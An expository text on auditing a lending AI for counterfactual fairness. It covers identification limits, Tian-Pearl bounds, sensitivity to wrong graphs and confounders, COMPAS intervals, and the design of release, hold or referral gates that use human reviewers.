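An auditor who has the correct causal graph and unlimited records may still be unable to answer a counterfactual question. An example with a single pass-or-fail check shows why.

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a lender runs one check on each applicant, and its AI approves everyone who passes. Write M = 1 for a pass and M = 0 for a fail. The graph has an arrow from group A to M, and the only other influence on M is a fair coin U, which is independent of group. At least two equations fit this graph:

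- M = U
- M = A XOR U, which is 1 if A and U differ and 0 if they are the same

The flip probability, which is the chance that changing an applicant's group changes the decision, is 0 for everyone if M = U and 1 for everyone if M = A XOR U.

Half of each group passes under either equation, so the records look the same. An experiment that randomly assigned applicants to groups would not help, because half of each group would still pass. The equations differ only in how an applicant's result in one group relates to the same applicant's result in the other, and no applicant takes the check in both.

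Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, explain the problem by counting unknowns. An applicant's result on a pass-or-fail check can depend on group in only four ways: pass in both groups, fail in both, pass only in group 0, or pass only in group 1. The shares of these four types add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, but the data give only two numbers, the pass rates of the two groups. M = U and M = A XOR U therefore produce the same pass rates, although the first is an equal mix of people who always pass and people who always fail, and the second is an equal mix of the other two types. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues show that a quantum version of the mechanism could supply the missing number, but a lender can't run its applicants through such a mechanism.

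If the coin is a random number in the lender's own software, the auditor can rerun the check with the same number and the group switched. The difficulty remains when U stands for something in the applicant's life.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem extends this example to structural causal models in general. For almost any such model, there is another that predicts the same records and the same result for every experiment but differs on at least one counterfactual. Similarly, for almost any model, there is another that predicts the same records but differs on the result of at least one experiment.

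"Almost never" here means that the models with a collapse have measure zero among all models. In the check example, the two pass rates are the coordinates of a point in a square. They determine the shares of all four types only if at least one rate is exactly 0 or 1. For example, if everyone in group 0 passes, anyone who fails in group 1 would have passed in group 0. These exceptions are the edges of the square, which have no area, so a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of lying on one.

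A real lender's check might still be one of the exceptions, since nobody chose it at random. The theorem also doesn't imply that the possible answers are far apart. If the pass rates were 99.9% in group 0 and 99% in group 1, the probability that an applicant from group 1 who failed would have passed in group 0 would be at least 0.9. The theorem concerns a whole level, so data may still answer some questions at that level.

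Yang and Bareinboim state in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that an analyst needs knowledge from the same level as the question or a higher one to answer it. For an applicant's counterfactual, that knowledge has to come from assumptions.

### Bounds on the flip probability

Even without further assumptions, data can limit the answer to a range. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds of this kind in 2000. Suppose 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 pass the check, and nothing influences both group and result. Let c be the unknown share of people who would pass only in group 1. The pass rates then fix the other three shares in terms of c:

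| Type of applicant | Share |
|---|---|
| Passes in either group | 0.7 − c |
| Passes only in group 0 | 0.2 + c |
| Passes only in group 1 | c |
| Fails in either group | 0.1 − c |

No share can be negative, so c is between 0 and 0.1.

An applicant from group 1 who failed either passes only in group 0 or fails in either group. The probability that this applicant would have passed in group 0 is (0.2 + c)/0.3, which is between 2/3 and 1. An applicant from group 1 who passed would have failed in group 0 with probability c/0.7, which is between 0 and 1/7. Writing p₀ and p₁ for the pass rates, the general bounds for an applicant from group 1 who failed are

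max(0, p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁) ≤ flip probability ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)/(1 − p₁)

With both rates at 0.5, as in the XOR example, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the data don't narrow the range.

Across all of group 1, between 20% and 40% of results depend on group. The smallest possible share equals the gap of 20 percentage points between the pass rates.

Collecting more information about each applicant can narrow the range for c, but adding more records would only make the pass rates more precise. Suppose half of each group already has an account with the lender, and group has no influence on who does. Account holders pass at rates of 100% in group 0 and 90% in group 1, and applicants without an account pass at rates of 80% and 50%, so the overall rates are still 90% and 70%. An account holder from group 1 who failed would certainly have passed in group 0. For a failed applicant from group 1 without an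 account, the probability of passing in group 0 is between 0.6 and 1.

Monotonicity, the assumption that nobody would pass in group 1 but fail in group 0, reduces the range to a single value. It sets c to 0, so an applicant from group 1 who failed would have passed in group 0 with probability 2/3, and one who passed would also have passed in group 0. The assumption is plausible if the check simply deducts points from everyone in group 1, but much less so if it uses different questions for the two groups. Records would contradict the assumption if group 1 passed more often than group 0, but they can't confirm it, because every value of c from 0 to 0.1 gives the same pass rates.

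*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between informativeness and credibility, an idea taken from the economist Charles Manski. Some uses, including some gates, need only the range.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

The loan model gave a single answer for the refused applicant because its equations were stated in full. An auditor sometimes knows an equation's form, for example because an employer publishes its pay scale, and can then solve the equation for the noise.

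An auditor who knows less might assume additive noise, meaning that tenure is an unknown function of group, plus U_J. The average tenure in each group determines the function up to a constant that doesn't affect the answer. Moving anyone from group 1 to group 0 then adds two years to their tenure.

A weaker assumption is that tenure always rises with U_J, in both groups. The equation is then monotone in its noise, and a person keeps the same rank after a change of group. If F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of tenure in the two groups, someone in group 1 with tenure J would have had

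J_{A←0} = F₀⁻¹(F₁(J))

The applicant's tenure of five years is the second-longest of the five possible in group 1. The second-longest in group 0 is seven years, the same answer as before. Her income is the second-highest of the five possible for her group and tenure, and the second-highest for members of group 0 with seven years is 43 thousand.

Data can contradict additive noise, which requires tenure to have the same spread in both groups, but an equal spread does not confirm it. The alternative loan model in which everyone's noise changes sign in group 0 has the same spread and gives the applicant five years in group 0. Monotone equations are even harder to test because, for continuous variables, they can reproduce practically any distribution of tenure in each group. If people's ranks did change, neither records nor experiments would reveal it.

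Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give conditions under which every counterfactual has a single answer. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if each noise variable in one can be translated one-to-one into its counterpart in the other, and the translation preserves the noise distribution and the result of every equation. For example, one model might measure U_J in years and another in months, with the tenure equation adjusted to match. They prove that such models give the same answer to every counterfactual, so an auditor doesn't need to recover the noise in its original form.

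They also prove that models are exogenously isomorphic to each other if they share a causal order and an observed distribution, their noise terms are independent, and each equation is monotone in its noise. An equation must either always increase or always decrease with its noise, whatever the values of the other variables, which rules out the loan model with reversed signs. The proof assumes continuous variables with positive density everywhere, so it doesn't cover the pass-or-fail check, where many noise values can give the same result.

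Neural networks that generate images need such conditions because training does not select a unique model. Suppose a reversible network produces an image from the patient's group and two independent standard normal noise values. A second network does the same but first rotates the pair by 90 degrees whenever the patient belongs to group 0. Rotation leaves the distribution of the pair unchanged, so both networks produce the same distribution of images, and both can reproduce every real image exactly. But for the same patient from group 1, they produce different counterfactual images for group 0.

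Chen and Du describe four kinds of network that rule out such rotations by making the equations monotone in a fixed order. If a variable has several components, each can depend only on its own noise and that of earlier components. The answer is then unique but not necessarily correct. For an X-ray image, a designer would have to order the pixels, and there is no obvious reason why one order would describe how the image arises better than another.

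### What an experiment can reach

Some counterfactuals can be tested by experiment. Yang and Bareinboim's example is the effect of a diet on people who would naturally have followed another one. The experimenter records which diet each person was about to follow and then assigns one at random. The results for people who were about to follow one diet but were assigned the other show what would happen if those who naturally follow the first diet switched to the second. Yang and Bareinboim credit this procedure, counterfactual randomisation, to earlier work by Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl.

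The auditor can do something similar for the lender's check if the check reads group from a form. They record each applicant's actual group and randomly change the entry that the check receives. This gives the pass rate that members of group 1 would have had if the check had read them as group 0.

No experiment can measure the share of people who would have one outcome under one treatment and the opposite outcome under the other. In the check example, this share is the 0.2 + c of applicants who would pass only in group 0. The same problem arises when we ask what result an applicant who failed in group 1 would have had in group 0. An auditor could avoid it by asking only about the average member of group 1, but would then not be using the result of the applicant's own check.

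Yang and Bareinboim also separate the testable assumptions in a causal graph from the rest. In one of their graphs, a person's diet influences both weight and cholesterol, and nothing else connects the two. This implies that weight and cholesterol are unrelated in records of people on the same diet. If the graph is also read as a claim about counterfactuals, it implies that the weights a person would have under each of two diets are jointly independent of their cholesterol levels under those diets. This stronger claim supports more inferences, but parts of it can't be tested by any experiment. Yang and Bareinboim define two intermediate kinds of graphical model, which go beyond what ordinary experiments can test but include only claims that counterfactual randomisation could test in principle.

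### Intervals for COMPAS scores

Rho and colleagues developed a way to calculate ranges for counterfactual fairness without assuming a form for the equations, provided that every observed variable has a finite number of values. The method has three steps:

1. A search algorithm uses the data to narrow down the possible causal graphs, and the auditor rules out more using background knowledge.
2. For each remaining graph, a sampler draws many sets of equations and noise distributions that fit the records.
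3. The auditor computes the counterfactual in each sampled model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers.

The sampler can cover every possible kind of noise because a finite number of noise values is always enough, just as four types of applicant were enough for the check. With four two-valued variables, Rho and colleagues need at most 17 values for each noise variable. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true values of all three estimated effects.

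They then applied the method to COMPAS scores published by the news organisation ProPublica, using each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and number of prior offences. They reduced every variable to two values, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows how much a woman's probability of a high score would have changed if she had been a man.

| Charge | Prior offences | 95% interval for the change | Width |
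|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | Two or fewer | +8 to +47 points | 39 points |
| Felony | Two or fewer | −6 to +31 points | 37 points |
| Misdemeanour | More than two | −36 to +7 points | 42 points |
| Felony | More than two | −41 to −2 points | 39 points |

Two of the four intervals include zero, and all four give at most a rough idea of the effect's size. They also describe net changes, so the flip probability could be larger.

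For race, Rho and colleagues report a much narrower interval for the spurious effect, from 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points. The spurious effect is the part of the gap between Black defendants and others that comes from common causes of race and score. The interval is narrow because their graph assumes no causal path from race to the score. This assumption makes the counterfactual effect of race zero and the spurious effect equal to the whole recorded gap of 25.4 points, which the data determine. An error in the graph could change both results.

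The intervals are also narrower than the full range of answers consistent with the data. They depend on how often the sampler draws each model, and the data can't remove this dependence where several models fit equally well. In the check example, if the sampler draws every value of c from 0 to 0.1 equally often, the 95% interval for an applicant from group 1 who failed is 0.675 to 0.992. This excludes 2/3, the correct answer if the check is monotone. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the full range with the lowest and highest sampled values.

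### Why black-box predictors are never causally interpretable

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the idea of identification to predictors that work from images. Each model in the paper consists of a predictor and the process that produces its inputs. A class of these models is causally interpretable for a given counterfactual question if any two models in the class that agree on the observed joint distribution of features, images and predictions also agree on the answer. Interpretability in this sense does not depend on whether a person can follow the predictor's calculations.

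Hwang and colleagues' main example is a predictor that rates faces as attractive or not, using only the pixels. It rates a smiling man with high cheekbones as attractive, and they ask whether it would still have done so if he had not smiled. They construct two models. In one, the rating depends on the smile, and in the other it depends on whatever caused the smile, such as a good mood, which also affects the image separately, perhaps by showing in the eyes. The smile and its cause always occur together, so both models give every photo the same rating. But if the man had not smiled, only the second model would still have rated him attractive.

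Hwang and colleagues prove that data cannot settle what a black-box image predictor would have output if a feature had been different. This holds for every feature and every causal graph of the features, because all the features influence the image and the data do not determine how a particular image would have looked with one of them changed. An auditor can still run the predictor on a generated image, as Ma and colleagues did with X-rays, but the result then depends on the assumptions built into the generator.

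Replacing the pixels with named features does not always solve the problem. Suppose the predictor rates a face as attractive if it has a smile or high cheekbones, and smiling raises the cheekbones. Hwang and colleagues give two models that produce identical data. The probability that the man would still have been rated attractive without the smile is 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in the other. In both, 60% of smiling faces and 30% of unsmiling faces have high cheekbones. By the same arithmetic as for the check, these rates allow any probability from 0 to 0.5.

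Their criterion for avoiding this depends on W, the set of features that the question changes. A predictor is causally interpretable for that question exactly when it uses only features in W and features that W does not influence. For the question about smiling, it may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones, which smiling influences. The designer needs to know only what smiling influences, not the whole graph. The counterfactual can then be calculated by changing the smiling attribute in the features estimated from the image. This gives the right answer because nothing else that the predictor uses would have changed.

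A predictor restricted to permitted features has to give up useful information. For any list of questions, there is a single largest set of permitted features, and adding questions can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Hwang and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits with a bar at the top, where the digit influences the bar. A predictor that used all three features was the most accurate, but its estimated answers to questions about changing the digit had large errors. The largest permitted set for those questions was digit and colour, which gave correct estimates but lower accuracy. Using the digit alone was also permitted but was the least accurate. How much accuracy a real system would lose depends on how much the excluded features add to the prediction.

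In the loan model, group influences both tenure and income, so the lender's AI fails the criterion for do(A = 0), even though its formula is simple enough to check by hand. The only variable the AI could use and still meet the criterion is group itself. An AI that decided by group alone would openly discriminate, so the criterion can't serve as a test of fairness.

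## Wrong graphs and hidden confounders

Data may not determine a counterfactual even when the causal graph is correct, and the graph and the fitted equations may also be wrong. A sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong they would have to be to reverse the audit's result.

### How much error reverses the verdict

Let b be the number of years by which belonging to group 1 shortens tenure, and c the number of thousands by which it lowers pay directly. The loan model has used b = 2 and c = 4. Moving the refused applicant to group 0 adds b years to her tenure. Those years raise her income by 3b, and the direct effect adds c. The AI counts income once and tenure twice, so her counterfactual score is

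43 + (3b + c) + 2b = 43 + 5b + c

The decision flips when 5b + c is at least 7. The table shows how large b has to be for different values of c.

| Direct effect on pay, c | Smallest b that flips the decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 years |
| 2 thousand | 1 year |
| 4 thousand | 0.6 years |
| 7 thousand | 0 years |

A sensitivity analysis reports such thresholds next to the best estimate. With c = 4, the verdict holds unless more than 70% of the estimated two-year effect on tenure is spurious. Somebody who knows the labour market then has to judge whether that much of it could plausibly be spurious.

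Other verdicts are much more fragile. Another member of group 1 has five years in the job and an income of 27 thousand, which gives 37 points. According to the model, this person would have 51 points in group 0, so the flip probability is again 1. But the flip requires b to be at least 1.8, and correcting a slight overestimate of b would reverse the verdict.

To test whether a hidden cause could explain an estimated effect, an analyst assumes a hidden cause of a certain strength, estimates the effect again, and increases the strength until the effect disappears. The analyst has to assume the strength because it usually can't be estimated from the data. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is believable. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) trace this reasoning back at least to Jerome Cornfield's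 work on smoking and lung cancer.

### Six sources of error

Leaving out the arrow from group to tenure sets b to 0, so the audit misses the flip. Leaving out the direct arrow from group to income matters less. If the analyst refits the income equation without group, a year of tenure appears to add about 3.7 thousand to income, because the tenure coefficient now includes part of the effect of group. The applicant's score is then about 54. A missing arrow can also cause a false alarm. If employers paid members of group 1 an extra 5 thousand at the same tenure, her correct score in group 0 would be 48, but a model refitted without the direct arrow from group to income would give about 51.

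**A reversed edge.** Suppose higher pay makes people stay longer, but staying longer does not raise pay. The group verdict doesn't change. Group 1 still has two years less tenure and 10 thousand less income on average, so additive equations again give the applicant seven years and 43 thousand. But under do(J = 7) her income would stay at 33 thousand and her score would be 47, so the AI would fail the tenure test it passed before. Reversing an arrow into or out of the group variable is more serious. If the groups were married and unmarried people, and a steady job made marriage more likely, changing the group would not change tenure, and she would still be refused at 47 points.

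Suppose region is a hidden confounder. Members of group 1 more often come from a region where work is seasonal, but they don't live there because of their group. If the region accounts for one and a half of the two missing years, b is only 0.5 and the applicant scores 49.5. The audit has attributed the region's effect to her group. If the region had unusually steady jobs instead, it would hide part of the group's effect, and the audit could miss flips.

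A common cause of tenure and income, such as a long illness, can make a year of tenure look more valuable than it is. This can't change the group verdict in the loan model, because the total effect is still the difference between the group averages, 14 points. But it can change the result of the tenure test, which the AI passes only if an extra year of tenure really raises income by at least 1.5 thousand.

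**Selection.** The lender has records only of people who applied. Suppose nobody with less than four years in the job applies. This excludes no one in group 0, but it raises the average recorded tenure in group 1 to five years, so the recorded gap shrinks from two years to one. With b = 1, the refused applicant still reaches 52 points, but the person on 37 points reaches only 46, and the audit misses that flip. If long-serving members of group 1 did not apply because they expected a refusal, the recorded gap would be too wide and the audit could report flips that are not real.

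Selection does this by making the noise depend on group. Members of group 1 who have lasted four years are unusually persistent for their group, with an average U_J of 1, compared with 0 in group 0. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that most causal models in the fairness literature assume that the noise is independent of group. Such a model implies that the men who applied to law school would, if born female, have looked on average just like the women who applied. People who earn grades good enough to apply despite a disability that halves their study time are probably exceptional, but the model implies that without the disability they would have looked on average just like the applicants who don't have one.

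Fawkes and colleagues also derive a test that can refute these models when the attribute is sex, though passing it is not good evidence that a model is right. The test assumes that sex is as good as random in the general population. The Adult dataset, drawn from the US census, includes women at about 0.48 times the rate of men, yet it includes every woman in the census who meets certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours. If the noise were independent of sex, such a woman would have had a probability of 1/0.48, or about 2.1, of being in the data as a man, which is impossible.

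Random measurement errors in recorded tenure weaken its apparent link with pay. If the errors vary as much as true tenure does within each group, a year of tenure appears to add 1.5 thousand to pay instead of 3 thousand, and the direct pay gap appears to be 7 thousand instead of 4 thousand. The full audit still gives the applicant 57 points, but an audit that accepts tenure as a legitimate reason gives her 50 instead of 47 and reports a flip.

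Errors in outcome data can distort the tests of changes that ought to matter. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) give the example of a company that wants to predict how well its employees will perform and trains an AI on performance reviews, which are often discriminatory. They found such substitute outcomes in 69% of the realistic benchmark datasets they examined, and selection bias in 85%. Their sensitivity analysis covers group fairness metrics, of which demographic parity was the most robust.

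The world may have changed since the analyst fitted the model, a problem known as drift. If employers have stopped dismissing members of group 1 first and b has fallen to 0.5, the old model will wrongly report a flip for a new applicant with the same file, whose correct score is 49.5. If a recession has widened the gap, the old model will miss flips. The newest model can also be wrong, because the applicant's tenure and pay arose under earlier conditions.

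### Bounding the effect of confounding

Kilbertus and colleagues measure how far a counterfactually fair prediction stops being fair when noise terms share a hidden cause. Their first experiment uses the law-school survey. Race influences college grades and admission-test scores, and college grades also influence test scores. The method compares two models:

1. Fit Model A, which assumes that the noise terms for grades and scores are independent, and train a predictor of first-year grades on those noise terms alone.
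2. Choose a correlation p between the two noise terms and refit the equations to get Model B.
3. Use Model B to compute the grades and scores that each student would have had with a different race.
4. Use Model A to infer the noise from these counterfactual records, and run the predictor again.

If Model A were correct, the predictions would not change, so the average squared change measures counterfactual unfairness. The analyst repeats the calculation for larger values of p, up to a limit p_max, and plots the results as a curve.

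With three or more variables, each pair has its own correlation, and it is sometimes impossible for all of them to be at the limit at once. For example, if two variables are uncorrelated, a third cannot have a correlation above 0.71 with both. Kilbertus and colleagues use an optimiser to search for the worst combination of correlations within the limit. The search may miss the worst combination, so its result is not a guaranteed bound.

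They applied this version to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from race and from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. On both datasets, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, levelled off, and rose again near the end of the range. For the law-school data, they suspect that a slight flaw in the model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the last.

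At every correlation they tried, the fair predictor had lower unfairness than ordinary predictors trained with or without race. This comparison is not like for like, because they measured an ordinary predictor's unfairness by how far its outputs were from the fair predictor's, rather than by how much its outputs changed under a counterfactual.

The experiments also assume that race itself has no hidden common cause with the other variables. Correlated noise can matter in these experiments because the fitted equations may be nonlinear. It can't change the group verdict in the loan model, whose equations are linear with the same slopes in both groups. A hidden cause shared by group and tenure, such as the region with seasonal work, would be a harder test.

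### Several causal models at once

If experts disagree about the graph, an auditor can run the audit under each expert's model. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues train predictors to be fair under several models at once, and show why requiring exact fairness is too strict. In the loan model with b = 2, a fair rule has to treat the applicant's file of five years and 33 thousand like a group 0 file of seven years and 43 thousand. With b = 0, it has to treat her file like a group 0 file of five years and 37 thousand. Under the first model, that file has its own counterpart in group 1, with three years and 27 thousand. Each additional model links more files, until the only fair rule is to give everyone the same decision.

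Russell and colleagues therefore allow small differences. If f is the predictor's output, it is approximately fair for a person when

P(|f(actual record) − f(counterfactual record)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability reflects what the model leaves uncertain about that person. Training minimises prediction error plus a penalty for every model under which the difference exceeds ε. They increase the penalty until the condition holds for 95% of people in all the models.

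They tried this with two models each of the law-school data and the COMPAS data, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. In both cases they could trade accuracy for fairness. On COMPAS, even under strict settings, the predictors did much better than one that gives everybody the same answer.

Russell and colleagues argue against averaging the fair predictors from different models, because the average may be badly unfair under one of them, and a regulator may care about the worst case. Averaging causes a similar problem in an audit. If the applicant's decision flips under b = 2 but not under b = 0, and the auditor gives these models probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the average flip probability is 0.8. A reader could mistake this for uncertainty from an incomplete file, which a payslip could resolve. No document about the applicant would show which model is right, so the auditor should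 report both verdicts.

The method depends on a good list of models. In the published reviews of the paper (NIPS, 2017), one reviewer asked where the list would come from and objected that every model on it needs complete equations and noise distributions. Another noted that the paper does not address how to weigh the models. A short list can also give false reassurance. The refused applicant's decision flips under both b = 2 and b = 1, but that does not show whether it would flip if the true value were 0.5.

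### A distribution over equations

When experts agree on the graph but not on the equations, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to a family of curves that could relate a variable to its causes. Each curve implies its own noise values for a person and its own counterfactual, and the method averages over all of them. In the loan example, if an auditor found that the total effect 5b + c had a normal distribution with mean 14 and standard deviation 4, the flip probability would be 0.96 instead of 1.

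Karimi and colleagues used the method for recourse, meaning advice on what a rejected person could do to be accepted. They built a seven-variable loan model with known equations, so they could check whether the advice worked. The table shows their results for a linear classifier. Cost is the size of the recommended change relative to each variable's range.

| Basis of the advice | Advice that worked | Average cost |
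|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| Best-fitting straight lines | 19% | 15.4% |
| Best-fitting curves | 41% | 15.6% |
| Distribution over equations | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

The more reliable methods require people to make larger changes. Part of the gain in reliability comes from this safety margin. The methods with a single set of equations recommended changes that only just reached the threshold, so a small error was enough to make the advice fail. With two other classifiers, advice based on straight lines worked in 80% and 94% of cases.

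The method assumes that the graph is correct, that there are no hidden confounders, and that the noise is additive and normally distributed. It therefore accounts for uncertainty about the shape of the equations but not for errors in the graph. The method in the last row of the table makes no assumption about the equations. It averages over people who match the applicant on every variable that the action does not affect. For a change of group in the loan model, there is no such variable, so it averages over the whole population and the answer is again the 52% approval rate.

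### Where graphs come from and what can refute them

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles, too many to consider one by one. Experts can often rule out many of them by time order, since a person's job, for example, can't affect their sex at birth. Discovery algorithms search for graphs that fit the independences in the records, but several graphs usually fit equally well. Since every pair of variables in the loan graph is connected, the records fit all six possible orderings of group, tenure and income. Stating that group comes first leaves two, which differ in the direction of the arrow between tenure and income. An experiment could help decide between them, such as giving randomly chosen employees a pay rise and checking whether they stay longer.

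Missing arrows are easier to refute. If group had no influence on tenure and shared no cause with it, both groups would have the same distribution of tenure, but the records show a two-year gap. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from group to tenure therefore has to attribute the gap to a hidden confounder or selection, and the auditor can ask for evidence.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, build uncertainty about the graph into the audit. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and fit a causal model to every graph the algorithm allows. They report the range of switch rates, which are the shares of refusals and approvals that change when the protected attribute changes. In a test on 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute and two other variables, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs.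 When they told the algorithm that the protected attribute came first, the number of graphs fell to 109, and the ranges became much narrower.

Predictions can vary little from graph to graph and still be wrong. When Valério and colleagues ruled out any arrow from the protected attribute to one of the two variables, the predictions varied less across graphs than in any other scenario, and the switch rates fell. A lender who persuaded the auditor to rule out a real arrow could therefore get an audit that looks both favourable and certain. The study's algorithm also assumes that the data have no hidden confounders and no selection bias, so resampling can't reveal either problem.

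### Matching an action to an intervention

A correct graph can still give a wrong forecast if a real action does not correspond to the intervention in the model. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) describes a novelist whose causal model predicts higher sales for romance than for science fiction. In the model, genre is the label that the bookseller gives the book. The novelist could learn to write romance, or write science fiction designed so that the bookseller's software mislabels it as romance. Both actions set genre to romance, but there is little reason to expect the same sales from each.

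A counterfactual that changes someone's sex depends on when the change takes place. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic note that if it takes place when the person applies to law school, their grades already exist and should stay the same. The right test is then an attribute swap. If the change takes place at birth, the grades may change too, and so may the decision to apply.

Johnston and colleagues propose relying on precedent, the assumption that people have taken the same action before in similar circumstances and that the data include the results. Precedent can justify treating an action as an intervention when it is combined with an independence found in the data and an assumption about how causal mechanisms relate to each other. In the loan example, staying in a job for two more years has plenty of precedent. But the applicant's employer could also bring her to seven years by crediting her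 with earlier service at a sister company. That might not raise her pay, in which case she would score 47 instead of the 53 the model gives for do(J = 7).

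## From audit result to release, hold or referral

A gate has to turn the flip probability into an action, and any action can be a mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing a decision that depends on a forbidden reason, and H the cost of holding a decision that does not. At a flip probability of p, releasing has an expected cost of pL and holding has an expected cost of (1 − p)H. Holding is therefore cheaper when

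p > H / (H + L)

If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful hold, L = 4, H = 1 and the threshold is 0.2. The gate holds the first applicant's refusal, which has a flip probability of 1. It also holds the second applicant's refusal, which has a flip probability of 0.5 because the lender knows only roughly what she earns.

Referring a case to a loan officer also has a cost. If that cost is 0.3, referral costs less than release when p is above 0.075 and less than a hold when p is below 0.7. The second applicant falls between these values, and the loan officer can settle her case by asking for a payslip. A referral that costs more than 0.8 is never worthwhile, because at every p either releasing or holding costs 0.8 or less. The cost of referral should also include the expected cost of the loan officer's mistakes.

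Machine learning researchers call this third choice the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the classic version, Chow's rule of 1970, for two possible answers and equally bad errors. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of c, the system chooses an answer with a probability above 1 − c and refers the case if neither answer qualifies. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. Auditors often can't meet this condition because they have only a range for the flip probability.

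### Gates for ranges

When the audit result is a range, the gate releases the decision if the upper bound is at or below the threshold, holds it if the lower bound is above the threshold, and refers it otherwise. The table applies this rule, with a threshold of 0.2, to the ranges derived earlier for members of group 1 who took the lender's pass-or-fail check.

| Pass rates in groups 0 and 1 | Result of the check | Flip probability | Action |
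|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | Fail | 2/3 to 1 | Hold |
| 90% and 70% | Pass | 0 to 1/7 | Release |
| 50% and 50% | Fail | 0 to 1 | Refer |

In the first two rows, every value in the range leads to the same action, so the auditor does not need to narrow the range. In the last row, the data do not help the auditor choose an action.

If nobody is available to take referrals, the gate has to choose between release and hold, and reasonable rules can give different answers. Take a range from 0 to 0.3. Releasing could have an expected loss of up to 1.2 and holding one of up to 1, so a gate that minimises the worst expected loss holds the decision. Another rule minimises the worst regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best action. The worst regret is 0.5 for releasing and 1 for holding, so a gate using this rule releases the decision. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial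 Identification* (2021) concludes that no rule is best in every sense when only bounds are available. It adds that a rule might take account of people's own attitudes to risk. For example, applicants may differ in whether they prefer a quick answer or would rather wait for a review.

*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) evaluates rules by their worst expected regret and allows them to choose at random. For the range from 0 to 1, a gate that held 80% of decisions at random would have a worst expected regret of 0.8, compared with 1 for holding them all. But it would treat applicants with identical files differently, which is hard to defend in an audit meant to detect arbitrary treatment. A referral with a loss below 0.8 avoids random choice and has a lower worst expected regret.

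### How many flags are real

An audit can also make mistakes because its causal model is wrong. Suppose 2% of 10,000 decisions truly depend on a forbidden reason, and the audit flags 90% of those decisions (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a forbidden reason | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
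| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flags are correct, because the 5% error rate applies to the much larger group of decisions that did not depend on a forbidden reason. Holding all 670 flagged decisions is still worthwhile under the weights used above. The 490 wrongful holds and 20 wrongful releases do 570 units of harm in total, while releasing everything would do 800. But if fewer than about 1.4% of decisions depended on a forbidden reason, holding every flagged decision would do more harm than having no gate.

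If a lender's AI were as biased as the one in the loan model, where 48% of decisions depend on group, 94% of the flags from the same audit would be correct. The lender would do better to replace the AI than to review thousands of its decisions.

The first applicant's flip probability of 1 does not account for the chance that the loan model is wrong. The threshold rule needs a probability that does, so the auditor has to estimate the audit's error rates and the share of decisions that depend on a forbidden reason. Simulated cases can help estimate the error rates, although real cases may be harder to audit. The share is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the counterfactuals to count those decisions.

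A second audit of the flagged decisions can help if its errors are independent of the first audit's. If it were also as accurate as the first, it would flag 162 of the 180 real cases again but only about 25 of the 490 false alarms, so 87% of the decisions flagged twice would be real cases. Two audits that use the same graph will share many errors, so the second one needs different assumptions or new evidence.

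### Reviewers and the cost of delay

If the 10,000 decisions are one month's work and two loan officers can each review 250 cases a month, the 670 flags exceed their capacity by 170. After six months, 1,020 cases would be waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal when the volume stays above capacity, and proposes limiting how much reaches the reviewers. It also warns that a filter run by AI adds the AI's own errors, while a filter run by people uses up the time it was supposed to save. A counterfactual gate is also such a filter, and in this example its false alarms take up most of the reviewers' time.

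*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long cases wait in the queue and how often reviewers override the system. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to accept delay, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. The paper also suggests adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. In the loan example, these could be refusals of invented applicants, constructed so that the refusal depends on the applicant's group.

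Giving reviewers more material can increase false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied language models that check other AI systems' work. Adding a detailed record of how the work was done reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. When half the items are flawed, adding the record is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. By the same arithmetic, if only 2% are flawed, a miss would have to do more than 700 times as much harm.

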